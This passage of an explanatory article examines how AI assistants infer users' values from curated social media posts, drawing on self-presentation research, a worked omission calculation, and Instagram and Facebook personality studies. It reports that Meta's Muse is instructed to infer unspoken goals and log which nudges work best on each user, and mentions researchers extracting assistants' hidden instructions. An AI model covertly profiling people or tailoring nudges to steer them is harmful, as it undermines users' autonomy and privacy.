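# AI assistants that learn a person's values from their curated online self

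## How an assistant forms a picture of its user from online traces

AI assistants increasingly adapt their answers and actions to each user, which developers call personalization. An assistant can draw on the user's past messages to it, on email and calendars the user has connected, or on the user's social media posts. Posts are plentiful and easy to collect. But people write them for an audience and control what it sees in order to shape its impression of them, leaving out what they would rather hide. Psychologists and sociologists call this self-presentation. An assistant that learns from posts may therefore learn the image a person presents, and then plan, shop or write to suit that image instead of the person.

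Suppose a sales manager has a month of leave coming. Her Instagram feed for the past three years consists of beaches, airport lounges, a marathon medal and two promotions. She asks an assistant with access to the account to plan the month, and it proposes a trek in Patagonia followed by a management course in Lisbon. She would rather stay at home, sleep late, repaint the kitchen and see her sister, but she has never thought any of these worth posting about.

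The manager's feed shows her posted self, the picture of a person formed by what they publish online under their own account. Her private behaviour is what she does or says without a public audience, such as her purchases, her searches and her messages to her sister. Whenever the assistant answers or acts, it relies on a user model, a stored or inferred description of the user. A digital double, which many papers call a "digital twin", is a language model set up to answer as one real person would. An assistant would suggest a trip to Patagonia to the manager, while her double might tell a colleague that she would love to go.

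Misalignment has wider uses in AI research, but here it means a gap between what an assistant pursues for a user and what that user values. A user's preferences can conflict. The manager may tell friends that she wants adventure (a stated preference), spend most of her free weeks at home (a revealed preference), and on reflection stand by either one (an endorsed preference). Whether the Patagonia plan is misaligned depends partly on which of these preferences counts.

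### From posts to a plan

Software first gathers the user's posts and captions, photographs (which an image model can turn into written descriptions), likes, and any conversations with the assistant. In the talk *From Sight to Insight*, Dong (2025), a researcher at Meta, sorted such digital footprints into active ones, like emails, posts and online forms, and passive ones, like websites visited and music played. These categories don't account for audience, so an email to one friend and a post to nine hundred followers both count as active.

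Rereading three years of material for every question would be slow and expensive, so developers condense the material, search it or train a model on it. A language model can summarize the traces into a short written profile, which the software adds to the start of each new request. Retrieval keeps the traces in a searchable store. When a question arrives, the software finds the entries closest to it in meaning and adds only those to the prompt. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the person's own material. The model stores what it learns in its numerical weights, where the user cannot read or correct it line by line. A product may combine these methods. The assistant then answers the question or acts on it, for example by drafting the itinerary or booking the flights.

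Collection loses some information about the audience. The record may hold a caption without the list of people who could see it, and it never holds the photographs that the manager decided not to post. Summarizing removes most of what remains. A post that she wrote with her head of department in mind becomes "loves travel, career-driven", which doesn't show whom she was addressing. Retrieval can preserve the audience if the developer stores it with each entry. Fine-tuning blends the person's material unless the developer labels the training text with its intended readers.

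*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) presents a research system that infers people's values from their private chats on services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It keeps a separate profile for each relationship, so the values a user expresses to an adviser are not mixed with those they express to family. The user uploads one chat log per person or group. The software splits the log wherever two hours pass without a message and replaces the writers' names with generic labels before a language model reads the text. The model rates each piece for ten values on a scale from 1 to 5, and the software averages the ratings, giving more weight to pieces that reveal more.

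The rating scale lets the model return "no data" for a value. In pilot tests without that option, models gave artificially low ratings to values that hadn't come up in a conversation. The manager's feed contains no evenings at home, so a system that couldn't record missing evidence could easily rate them as unimportant to her.

A bad plan can also come from the model's default answer, the one it gives for a typical person when it has no information about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement about memory in ChatGPT, gives an example. When asked to plan a few days in Singapore with no memory of the user, the model suggests Marina Bay, Chinatown and a choice of botanic garden or beach. With memory of earlier travel planning, it builds the days around wildlife photography, air conditioning and quiet dinners. If the manager's assistant would have sent anyone with a free month to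 Patagonia, her posts did not cause the mistake, and better posts would not have prevented it.

### Traits and values

A phrase like "loves travel, career-driven" mixes two things that psychologists keep apart. One is a trait, a stable tendency in how a person behaves. Researchers usually measure traits on five dimensions, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). The standard questionnaires present short descriptions, such as being talkative or tidy, and ask people how well each one fits them. A person's score on a dimension is the average of their answers to its items. Friends can fill in the same form about the person, which gives researchers a second opinion.

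A value is a general goal that a person ranks against other goals. The most widely used list, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, where neighbours such as achievement and power share a motivation and values on opposite sides conflict. Stimulation is opposite security, conformity and tradition, while achievement and power are opposite benevolence and universalism. Researchers usually measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read descriptions of what matters to various people and rate how much they resemble each one. The answers give a single overall ranking of the ten values for each respondent. Koo and colleagues point out that such a ranking cannot show whether someone expresses different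 priorities to different people.

The circle of values makes trade-offs easy to interpret, but it could also spread an error from one value to others. A user model that relied on it would treat the manager's posts about beaches and promotions as signs that she values stimulation and achievement. It might then infer that she cares less about security and benevolence, which are plausibly the values that a month at home near her sister would serve.

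Knowing a person's traits is not enough to know their values, because people can behave the same way for different reasons. Two equally conscientious people may both work late, one to win recognition and the other to pay the mortgage. Measures of traits and values do correlate (agreeable people tend to rank benevolence highly, for instance), but only loosely, so a trait is weak evidence of a value. An assistant could correctly infer from the manager's feed that she is extraverted and still not know what she wants from a month off.

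To score a user model, researchers need a reference measure, which is a measurement they treat as the truth about the person. Very often this is a questionnaire the person filled in. But people can shape the impression they give on a questionnaire too, so a mismatch between a profile and a questionnaire does not by itself show which is wrong.

### What Muse and ChatGPT collect and store

In September 2026, Meta released Muse, an assistant that carries out tasks such as booking travel and sending email. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it works across the apps a person chooses to connect, learns from conversations, and keeps the person's data on a dedicated virtual machine in the cloud. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026) lists email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps among the connections Muse needs. Meta says that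 it does not share conversations or stored data with its advertising systems, and that users can tell Muse to forget particular things.

Meta's announcement describes what Muse remembers only as "what matters to a person". Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, obtained Muse's extracted instructions, which are much more specific, and passed them to WIRED. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) relays WIRED's finding that Muse keeps an internal page for each person in the user's life, including people the user follows, with headings such as Facts, History, In common and Open Threads. Under the instructions, an invented detail is worse than a blank page.

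TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Muse updates its files on the user every hour from chats, messages and emails that it has read, and analyses the day's conversations every night. Its instructions are to infer goals that the user has "not said out loud" and to note which prompts work best on that user, such as short nudges after 10 p.m. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings.

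Most of this evidence is private behaviour. In *Meta launches Muse personal AI*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that Muse connects to users' Facebook and Instagram profiles for context, but does not specify what it takes from them. The only Instagram example in Meta's announcement is Muse turning a recipe video the user saved into a grocery list, and saving a video is closer to a private choice than to a post. None of these accounts describes Muse using people's own posts to infer what they want, though the connection may well give it access to those posts.

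ChatGPT's memory, by contrast, comes from its conversations with the user. Schneier (2025), in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, relayed a prompt that made the chatbot print its summary of a user. The summary was an explicit user model, with headings such as "Assistant Response Preferences" and "Helpful User Insights".

In October 2026, Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT Is Building Detailed Psychological Profiles of Its Users* reported on a study in which the chatbot had created 96% of the memories on its own initiative. The study, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) by Dash, Wu and colleagues, recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, through Prolific, a website for research participants. The participants used their right under European data protection law to request copies of their data, which they donated to the researchers. The researchers searched the logs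 for uses of the internal tool that writes memories and traced each entry back to the message that had triggered it. This gave 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people.

To find out who initiated each memory, the researchers searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". They found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%, and the 96% figure covers all the other cases. The method probably misses some requests, because the trigger words the paper lists are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even so, the gap is wide enough that ChatGPT very likely initiated most of the memories.

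Most of the memories that the chatbot created "unilaterally" had a basis in the user's history, according to a language model that Dash and colleagues used as a judge. It rated 77% of them as stated or paraphrased from that history, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One weakly supported entry, "User likes Nirvana", came from a request for similar bands. The check compares memories with conversations rather than with the users themselves, and someone who asks for bands like Nirvana on behalf of a nephew leaves the same trace as a fan.

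About half of the memories recorded a mental state. Of those, 73% included a desire, a category that covers preferences and goals, while 14% included an emotion. In the terms used above, ChatGPT was storing material closer to values than to traits, although a wish to eat better or change jobs is much narrower than any value on Schwartz's list.

The study examined individually saved notes, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, but the system has since changed. From 2025 a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming also drew on past chats, and the 2026 version synthesizes memory from many conversations without being asked. Users can read and correct a summary of this memory. Repeating the study may be difficult because current data exports no longer seem to contain the memory entries, according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT logs.

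When an assistant reads public posts, its picture of the person is distorted by whatever they did for their followers. An assistant that learns only from conversations avoids that distortion but has others, because people bring it their problems, their work and tasks they are doing for other people. If the manager's assistant had seen only her chats, it might have found months of questions about paint and insomnia and planned a different month. Findings about one kind of assistant do not carry over to the other without further evidence.

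### Four views of the posted self

The four main views differ on what posts reveal and which self an assistant should serve. The first is that posts are a performance for an audience, so an assistant that takes them at face value will serve the wrong person. The opposite view is that posts show fairly accurately what people are like, because it is hard to keep up a pretence for long in front of people who know you. The third is that people express different values in different company, without one self being true and another false, so a feed is accurate about one setting and a poor guide to the rest. The fourth, which is more about whom to serve than about accuracy, is that the self people choose to show may be the one they want to become, and that an assistant should respect that choice even where their private behaviour falls short of it.

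## The view that posts are a performance and mislead the assistant

If posts are a performance, they can mislead an assistant even when all of them are true. A sales manager who posts about her marathon and her beach trips but leaves out her evenings at home can give the assistant a badly wrong picture of her life.

### Performance and backstage

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the classic account in the 1950s, when he described everyday social life in the language of the theatre. When people meet, each has reasons to influence how the others see the situation, because it affects how the others treat them. Goffman defined a performance as everything a person does in front of a particular set of observers that has some influence on them. He called managing the impression those observers form "impression management", which is close to what psychologists now call self-presentation.

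Performers may believe in their part completely. Goffman described a range from sincere performers, who believe their own act, to cynical ones, who don't, and he noticed that people move along it. In Shetland, where he did fieldwork, a couple from a farming background ran the tourist hotel. At first they put on middle-class manners for the guests, but over several years they became rather middle class themselves.

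He also thought that performances tend to be idealized, in that people display the values their society officially approves of more consistently than they live by them, and hide whatever doesn't fit. In his examples, some housewives kept a respectable magazine on the living-room table and a romance magazine in the bedroom. The approved image can also be a humble one. Some Shetland men who had given up subsistence farming still wore the boots and jerkin of a poor smallholder in public, and enjoyed their modern comforts in the privacy of their kitchens. An assistant therefore could not correct for performance just by discounting everything impressive.

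Goffman called the place where a performance happens the front region. In the back region, or backstage, performers routinely contradict the impression they give there. At the hotel, guests in the dining room saw middle-class service. In the kitchen, owners and staff ate together on first-name terms, wet socks dried over the kettle, and someone reshaped half-used pats of butter to serve again. The maids wanted the door between the two rooms open so they could carry trays through, but management wanted it shut. The manager's feed is a front region like the dining room, while her searches and messages to her sister are closer to the kitchen.

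Goffman separated what people deliberately communicate, mostly in words, from what they give away through their manner, which observers can use to check a performance. One Shetland woman listened politely while a visitor praised her cooking, and watched how fast and how eagerly he ate. Goffman believed that observers usually have the advantage, because people control their words better than their faces. That advantage is smaller with posts. The time of a post or a stray detail in the background of a photograph may still reveal something, but the person posting has chosen nearly everything else, and an assistant with access only to the feed can't check it against how that person behaves elsewhere.

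### Editing, delay and mixed audiences

Goffman was writing about people in each other's physical presence, so his account has to be extended before it applies to a feed. The communication researcher Joseph Walther did much of this in *Computer-Mediated Communication* (1996). He introduced the idea of "hyperpersonal" communication, in which messages sent through a computer produce warmer impressions and relationships than people normally form in person. He attributed the effect to the sender, the receiver, the channel and the feedback between them.

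The sender decides what to reveal and can rewrite it before anyone reads it, because the channel doesn't require an immediate reply. The manager can take forty photographs of a beach, pick one, and wait until the evening to write the caption. Someone talking across a table has few of these options. The receiver has little else to go on and may assume the best about what is left out. A university research group's summary, AURA Lab's *hyperpersonal model*, describes selective personas as inviting viewers to idealize them. A warm response then encourages the sender to carry on in the same way. Later, in *Selective self-presentation in computer-mediated communication* (2007), Walther examined the sender's part by looking at how long users spent composing messages, how they edited them, and how personal and complex their language was.

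Like a follower, a language model has to guess what her posts leave out, though it will not grow to like her as a follower might. It will probably assume whatever usually goes with posts about beaches and promotions in its training data, so its default answer will extend the impression she chose to give. DeAndrea and Walther (2011) studied how people explain Facebook profiles that are inconsistent with what they already know about the owner. A friend can notice such an inconsistency and allow for it, but an assistant that knows her only from her posts has nothing to compare them with.

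People who post also have to guess who will read them. The readers they have in mind, whom researchers call the imagined audience, may differ a good deal from the people who eventually see the post. Offline, as Goffman observed, people can keep their audiences apart and behave one way with customers and another with old friends. A social media account often puts all of these people in one place, which researchers call context collapse. In *Navigating virtual selves*, Stöven, Herzberg and Ibrahim (2024) explain that admitting a weakness may then be honest and welcome among friends but damaging in front of professional contacts. They add that posts can stay online for years and resurface, which gives people another reason to be cautious.

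A person with a mixed audience may leave out anything that some readers would take badly. The manager might never mention her insomnia because her head of department follows her, even though her sister would want to know. An assistant that finds no posts about poor sleep can't tell whether she sleeps well or is keeping quiet because of one reader. However, an imagined audience doesn't always affect how people write. In at least one experiment, reminding people of their social or professional readers before they wrote a post changed neither their language nor the time they took.

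These pressures can distort a feed because people leave things out, embellish what they include, and adapt to whatever the platform rewards. A correction that works for omission may have no effect on embellishment.

### Leaving things out

Omission alone can make a person's feed misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a person eats 1,000 meals in a year, 200 of them in restaurants. She posts half of her restaurant meals and one in fifty of the others. Her feed then shows 100 restaurant meals and 16 other meals, so restaurants account for 86% of the meals she posts but only 20% of the meals she eats.

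In general, let t be the true share of restaurant meals, a the rate at which she posts them, and b the rate at which she posts the rest. The restaurant share of her posts is

ta / (ta + (1 − t)b)

With t = 0.2, a = 0.5 and b = 0.02, this is 0.1 / 0.116, or 86%. The two rates affect the result only through their ratio. She is 25 times as likely to post a restaurant meal as any other, so true odds of 1 to 4 become posted odds of 25 to 4. If she posted both kinds at the same rate, however low, the share in her feed would on average match the true share.

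Collecting more posts does not correct the error. A statistician who treated 116 posts as a random sample of her meals would estimate the restaurant share at between about 80% and 92%, with 95% confidence. With 11,600 posts produced by the same habits, the range would narrow to roughly 85.6% to 86.8%. The true figure, 20%, is far outside both ranges. An assistant could therefore become more confident in a wrong estimate as it read more of her feed.

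If the assistant knew the posting rates, it could correct for them by weighting each post by the number of meals it represents. A restaurant post represents two meals, because she posts one in two, and any other post represents fifty. That gives 100 × 2 = 200 restaurant meals and 16 × 50 = 800 others, so restaurant meals are again 20% of the total.

The assistant can't work out those rates from the posts alone. The three people below each eat 1,000 meals a year and produce the same feed, with about 100 restaurant meals and 16 others.

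| True restaurant share | Restaurant meals posted | Other meals posted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 3.2% |
| 86% | 11.6% | 11.6% |

The assistant has two counts and three unknowns. Even if it knew how many meals she ate in total, it could not tell which of these people it was working for. It needs evidence from outside the feed, such as a bank statement, the unposted photographs on her phone, or a one-week record of everything she eats. Researchers face the same problem, and some address it by linking people's tweets to their survey answers.

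Sometimes even knowing the posting rates would not help. If b is zero, the restaurant share of her posts is 100% for any true share above zero, and no weighting can recover the meals she never posted. The manager is in this situation, since she has never posted an evening at home. The "no data" option that Koo and colleagues gave their model would help here by stopping it from scoring a missing value as a low one. It would help less with the diner, whose feed contains some home cooking, but far too little.

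An assistant that recovered the 20% still wouldn't know what she wants. She may eat at home because she can't afford to eat out more often, and look forward to every restaurant meal, in which case her posts reflect her preferences better than her average week does. The calculation shows only that an assistant can't infer how someone lives from how often things appear in their feed.

### Embellishing

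When people only leave things out, their posts are a biased selection of true things, but when they embellish, the individual posts become unreliable too. Mohd Nor, Iqbal and Shaari (2025), in *The Role of False Self-Presentation and Social Comparison*, separate idealized self-presentation, which highlights a person's real good points, from false self-presentation, which claims traits or behaviour the person doesn't have, though they acknowledge that the two overlap. A photograph of the one dry hour in a wet week at the coast is real, but the caption "perfect week" makes the post false.

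The weighting that corrected the restaurant figure does not help here, because it treats each post as representing a certain number of real events, and an invented event represents none. Suppose the manager had hidden in her hotel room throughout a work conference, then posted that she loved every minute. Knowing how often she posts about conferences would not reveal that the post was false.

Mohd Nor and colleagues also relay a distinction between "lying" behaviours, such as untruthful status updates, and "liking" behaviours, in which people like posts they don't really agree with or enjoy. On many platforms the author of a post can see who liked it, so a like may be a courtesy to a colleague. This is easy to overlook in a user model because likes seem less staged than posts, and an assistant might reasonably treat them as better evidence of taste.

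People sometimes make themselves look worse than they are, as the Shetland men did. Mohd Nor and colleagues note that some users deliberately present themselves in a negative light to gain sympathy or support. So without other evidence, an assistant that suspects distortion doesn't know in which direction to correct.

### Adapting to what a platform rewards

Platforms show people how many likes and shares their posts get, and people can learn from this which posts are popular. The most detailed evidence that they do learn this way concerns moral outrage on Twitter. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues first trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets that human readers had labelled for outrage. A tweet counted as outraged if its author seemed to feel an emotion such as anger or disgust in response to a breach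 of their morals, and blamed someone or wanted them punished.

The researchers then collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The others, who were less politically engaged on the whole, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines removed from a plane by force. For each user, the researchers compared the number of outraged tweets on a given day with the likes and shares that the previous day's outraged tweets had received. They adjusted for how much the user tweeted, how many followers the user had, how outraged the user had been over the past week, and how much feedback the user's other tweets received.

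When the feedback for outrage doubled, users expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. This is a tiny change for an individual, since someone who normally wrote ten outraged tweets a day would write about ten and a quarter. Brady and colleagues argue that the effect could build up over time and across a network, which is plausible, but the regression doesn't measure how much it changes one person over several years. They also found that people who had been tweeting for longer responded less, and suggest that these users had already made larger adjustments early on. If that is right, most of the adaptation in a ten-year-old account would have happened early, and an assistant would have few posts from before it for comparison.

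Posts by other people in the network also seem to influence users. Users whose contacts were more ideologically extreme expressed more outrage, even after adjustment for their own ideology, and their outrage depended less on likes. But angry people may choose angry contacts, and it is impossible to tell from the Twitter data whether they did that or learned outrage from their contacts.

To test cause and effect, the researchers ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 120 participants in each. Participants first scrolled through twelve tweets from their supposed new network. One group saw nine outraged tweets among the twelve, and the other saw none. Participants then chose thirty times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to post, and saw how many likes each choice earned. On the first choice, before any likes had arrived, the group with the outraged feed favoured outrage by odds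 of about five to one, while the other group leaned towards neutral tweets. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them more often as they went on. In the second, neutral tweets earned more likes for the group with the neutral feed, and that group shifted towards them.

So people moved towards whatever earned likes, and outrage was only one example. The researchers supplied the tweets and gave participants an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. The results therefore show that people can quickly learn what an audience rewards, but not how readily they would change what they say about their own convictions.

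Outrage does tend to get rewarded on real platforms. According to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, an earlier analysis by Brady and others found that each word with both moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. People also respond to likes when they post about other subjects. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* presents evidence from four large online datasets that posting follows the pattern of reward learning known from animal experiments. In an accompanying experiment, changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting again. These findings are about when people post, and are weaker evidence on whether the content drifts away from what they believe.

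The posting rates in the restaurant calculation will therefore change over time. If photographs of restaurant meals attract more likes than those of soup at home, the diner will tend to post restaurant meals even more often and soup less often. A correction an assistant worked out from last year's bank statements could then be wrong for this year's posts.

The Twitter study measured how much outrage people expressed, so Brady and colleagues could not tell how angry anyone felt. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) later surveyed Twitter users about how outraged they were when they tweeted, then asked observers to judge the same tweets. The observers consistently inferred stronger outrage than the users reported, especially if the observers spent a lot of time on social media to learn about politics. An assistant that interpreted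 tweets as these observers did would overestimate a user's anger even if the user had not exaggerated it.

### Do strangers see an idealized person on Instagram?

That possibility complicates much of the evidence for the performance view, including a study of Instagram. Harris and Bardey (2019), in *Do Instagram Profiles Accurately Portray Personality?*, recruited four women aged 18 to 29 with public accounts. Each rated her own personality from 1 to 7 on a ten-item questionnaire, with two items for each of the Big Five traits. Then 65 strangers looked at a screenshot of twelve images from each account and filled in the same questionnaire about its owner. The table lists each woman's own rating first and the observers' average second.

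| Account holder | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 / 4.61 | 6.0 / 4.28 | 5.0 / 4.45 | 6.5 / 3.83 | 7.0 / 5.20 |
| 2 | 3.5 / 5.12 | 3.5 / 3.06 | 6.5 / 3.87 | 5.0 / 4.70 | 6.0 / 5.91 |
| 3 | 5.0 / 5.14 | 4.0 / 5.64 | 4.5 / 4.92 | 2.0 / 2.88 | 5.5 / 5.13 |
| 4 | 3.5 / 3.61 | 5.5 / 4.05 | 6.5 / 5.36 | 1.5 / 3.62 | 6.5 / 5.60 |

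The two ratings differed significantly in 17 of the 20 comparisons, and many of the gaps were large. The first woman best illustrates the performance view. She described herself as rather quiet and very anxious, while strangers saw her as fairly outgoing and about average for anxiety. An assistant that shared the strangers' impression might book her into a group tour.

If the women had successfully presented idealized selves, however, strangers should have rated them more favourably than the women rated themselves. Counting lower neuroticism and higher scores on the other four traits as favourable, strangers gave the more favourable rating in only 6 of the 17 significant comparisons and the less favourable one in the other 11. They rated the fourth woman less favourably than she rated herself on every trait where the difference was significant. Harris and Bardey found no consistent pattern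 of idealization across the four accounts, though they read some individual gaps, such as the first woman's extraversion, as signs of it.

The observers' uncertainty would explain much of the table. People who can't tell what someone is like tend to guess something unremarkable, and in 15 of the 20 comparisons the observers' average was nearer the middle of the scale than the woman's own rating. A language model with too little information does something similar when it gives its default answer. Averages near the middle could also come from observers whose ratings differed and cancelled out.

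Harris and Bardey report that the observers agreed only weakly with one another. But their statistics appear to come from a test of whether some observers gave higher ratings than others across all four accounts, not whether they agreed about each woman. The average ratings suggest more agreement than reported, at least on agreeableness. Those averages ranged from 3.06 for the second woman to 5.64 for the third, while individual ratings of each woman typically varied by about one point around her average.

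Observers can agree and still be wrong if they share the same stereotypes. The six who gave interviews took frequent solo selfies as a sign of self-absorption and a pale, uniform colour scheme as a sign of organization. The fourth woman hardly showed her face. One observer "instantly made a character" for her, a shy and artistic photographer, but conceded that she might be loud and boisterous. The observers rated her neuroticism at 3.62, while she rated it at 1.5. It is hard to call that idealization, since it would mean she was trying to look more anxious than she felt.

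In the interviews, observers thought the third woman's account, with its group photographs, was the most authentic of the four. Yet they rated her 1.64 points more agreeable than she rated herself, a larger flattering gap than on any other trait for any of the women except the first woman's neuroticism. She may have been the most skilful performer, or she may have been modest on the questionnaire. The study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it uses each woman's self-ratings as the reference measure.

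That weakness also means the study can't rule out idealization. Two of the women rated themselves 6.5 out of 7 for conscientiousness, which may be flattering too. If both the feeds and the questionnaire answers were flattering, comparing them would hide the idealization the researchers were looking for. Four accounts are far too few to show what Instagram users do in general, and none of the questions were about the women's values.

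A better test would ask account holders what they are like and what they would ideally be like, and would also collect ratings from people who know them well. If strangers' impressions leaned towards the ideal where it differed from those ratings, that would be evidence of idealization rather than poor guessing. Back and colleagues compared impressions in this way using profiles on Facebook and a similar network, and found that strangers' impressions reflected the owners' actual personalities rather than their ideals.

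## The view that posts show what people are really like

Most people who post under their own names have followers who know them offline. If the sales manager announced a marathon she had never run, a colleague might well ask about it in the comments. On the second view, this scrutiny keeps people fairly honest, and an assistant can learn what someone is like by reading their posts.

Back and colleagues called this the extended real-life hypothesis, the idea that people use social networks to express their actual personalities, much as they do elsewhere in their social lives. The researchers gave two reasons why an idealized identity should be hard to create. Friends hold a profile's owner to account and give subtle feedback on the profile. Profiles also contain information about their owners' reputations that they can't easily control, such as the messages friends used to leave on a Facebook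 user's "wall".

Accountability works better against false claims than against omissions. The manager's followers can challenge what she posts, but most of them don't know what she left out, such as the weekends she spent at home instead of at the beach.

The argument about control depends on which material the assistant reads. Friends' comments and wall messages appear on a user's profile, but she didn't write them. An assistant that reads only her own posts therefore misses the evidence she had least control over.

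### Actual and ideal personalities on Facebook

Back and colleagues tested the hypothesis in a study published in 2010. They recruited 236 people aged 17 to 22: 133 Facebook users in the United States and 103 users of two similar German networks, StudiVZ and SchülerVZ. The researchers saved each profile before they mentioned social networks to its owner, so nobody could tidy up a profile for the study. Nine American and ten German undergraduate research assistants then looked through the profiles from their own country for as long as they liked and rated each owner on the Big Five traits.

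For the reference measure in the United States, the researchers combined each owner's self-ratings with ratings from four friends who knew the owner well. In Germany, they combined two questionnaires that each owner filled in about themselves. Owners in both countries also answered a short questionnaire a second time, describing themselves as they would ideally like to be.

The table shows how closely the observers' average ratings matched each measure. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

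| Trait | Actual personality | Ideal self | Ideal self, adjusted for actual personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The observers did better than chance on every trait except neuroticism, which strangers also find hard to judge in person. None of the adjusted correlations with the ideal self was statistically significant.

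Those adjusted figures are partial correlations. They are needed because people who are open to experience also tend to want to be open; actual and ideal openness correlated at 0.33. Observers who judged someone's openness correctly would therefore partly match that person's ideal, even if the profile contained no idealization. To remove this overlap, a researcher uses actual openness to predict both the ideal ratings and the observers' ratings, then correlates the prediction errors. The result shows whether, among equally open profile owners, those who wanted to be more open also came across as more open.

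If r(OI) is the correlation between observers' ratings and the ideal, r(OA) the one between observers' ratings and actual personality, and r(AI) the one between actual and ideal, the partial correlation is

(r(OI) − r(OA) × r(AI)) / √((1 − r(OA)²)(1 − r(AI)²))

For openness this is (0.24 − 0.41 × 0.33) / 0.86, or about 0.12. The published figure is 0.11, and the difference is due to rounding. So about half of the apparent match with the ideal came from the overlap between what people were like and what they wanted to be like. Adjusting for the ideal self instead made much less difference. The observers' ratings still correlated with actual openness at 0.37 and with actual extraversion at 0.32.

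### How much the Facebook result shows

The profiles reflected actual personality more than ideals, but only weakly. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.39 for extraversion means that observers using their average rating would correctly identify the more extraverted of two randomly chosen owners about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For neuroticism the figure is 54%. Averaging the ratings of nine or ten observers also cancels out many individual mistakes. Single observers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.25 for extraversion, so a single observer would be right about 58% of the time.

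The evidence against idealization has gaps too. Correlations measure whether observers rank people in the right order, so an error that is the same for everyone doesn't affect them. If every profile made its owner look one point more agreeable, all the figures in the table would stay the same. An assistant could then rank its users correctly and still overestimate how agreeable each one was. Young people who share an ideal, such as being outgoing, might well produce this kind of error.

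Flattering questionnaire answers could also hide idealization, as they could in Harris and Bardey's Instagram study. This concern is serious for the German half of the study, which used only self-ratings, and less serious for the American half, which had friends' ratings too. The results didn't differ significantly between the two countries. But friends also see the profiles, and may have believed some of what they saw there.

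The estimates are also subject to sampling error. With 236 people, a partial correlation of 0.11 is compatible with anything from about −0.02 to 0.23, so the results don't rule out modest idealization in openness or neuroticism. They do count against the stronger claim that profiles mainly show who people wish they were.

The participants were students or people of student age, and the researchers had finished collecting the data by 2009, when Facebook was five years old. Part of a profile then was a form for listing favourite films and music. A manager in her forties whose head of department follows her has more reason to be careful than a nineteen-year-old whose friends are mostly classmates. Back and colleagues suggested that later research look at older users and other networks. They also measured personality traits rather than values.

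Some later work extends the result beyond Facebook. Costello (2020), in *Human And Computerized Personality Inferences From Digital Footprints On Twitter*, found signs of users' personality in the language of their tweets, the accounts they followed and how they set up their profiles. There is also some evidence that people make similar impressions online and in person. *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation* describes an experiment by Weisbuch and colleagues in which people talked to a partner for five minutes. How much they liked the partner was consistent with how much observers liked the same person after seeing only that person's Facebook page.

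In *#Insta personality*, Osterholz, Mosel and Egloff (2023) studied 102 Instagram users and collected ratings from people who knew them, whereas Harris and Bardey had only four accounts and no ratings from friends. An article about this research for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, compares judging someone by an Instagram profile to looking through "a narrow keyhole". The comparison also fits the Facebook figures well, because observers can learn something real about a person from a profile, but not much.

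### What readers learn from ordinary posts

Profiles probably reveal more than the posts an assistant would mostly read, because people use profiles to describe who they are, while a status update is usually a brief remark about something that just happened. In *The self online*, Wang, Khuu and Jivotovski (2023) tested what readers could learn from updates alone. They asked 158 students at Cornell University to rate themselves on six characteristics and provide screenshots of their 20 most recent Facebook posts. Six other students read the posts with their photographs and links, and another six read only the text.

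Readers' ratings of extraversion correlated with the users' own at 0.28 for the full posts and 0.23 for the text alone. The other ten correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.16. Readers could tell almost nothing about how independent people considered themselves or how connected they felt to others.

However, the readers often agreed with each other. Their ratings of connectedness were among the most consistent in the study, yet had practically no relationship with what the users reported. These results suggest that an assistant's developer would be wrong to treat agreement between several models reading the same feed as a sign of accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair to the readers, because the questionnaire asked how connected people had felt in the past week, and twenty posts can go back much further.

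Wang and colleagues also asked the users to write ten statements about who they were, and the readers to write ten about each user. On average, fewer than two of a reader's statements matched the user's own. Only about one reader's list in eleven contradicted the user's when the readers saw the full posts, and about one in five did when they saw only text. Nearly all the remaining statements were about things the user hadn't mentioned. Two short lists on different subjects can hardly contradict each other, so the low rate of contradiction is weak evidence that the posts were truthful. But it suggests that someone who reads a person's posts is more likely to describe that person differently from how they describe themselves than to contradict them.

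Twenty posts is a small sample when an assistant might have thousands. The readers also saw no comments from friends, which Back and colleagues considered an important check on self-presentation. Both differences could make an assistant more accurate, though more posts would help only if the missing information appears in the feed.

### Measuring authenticity with likes and status updates

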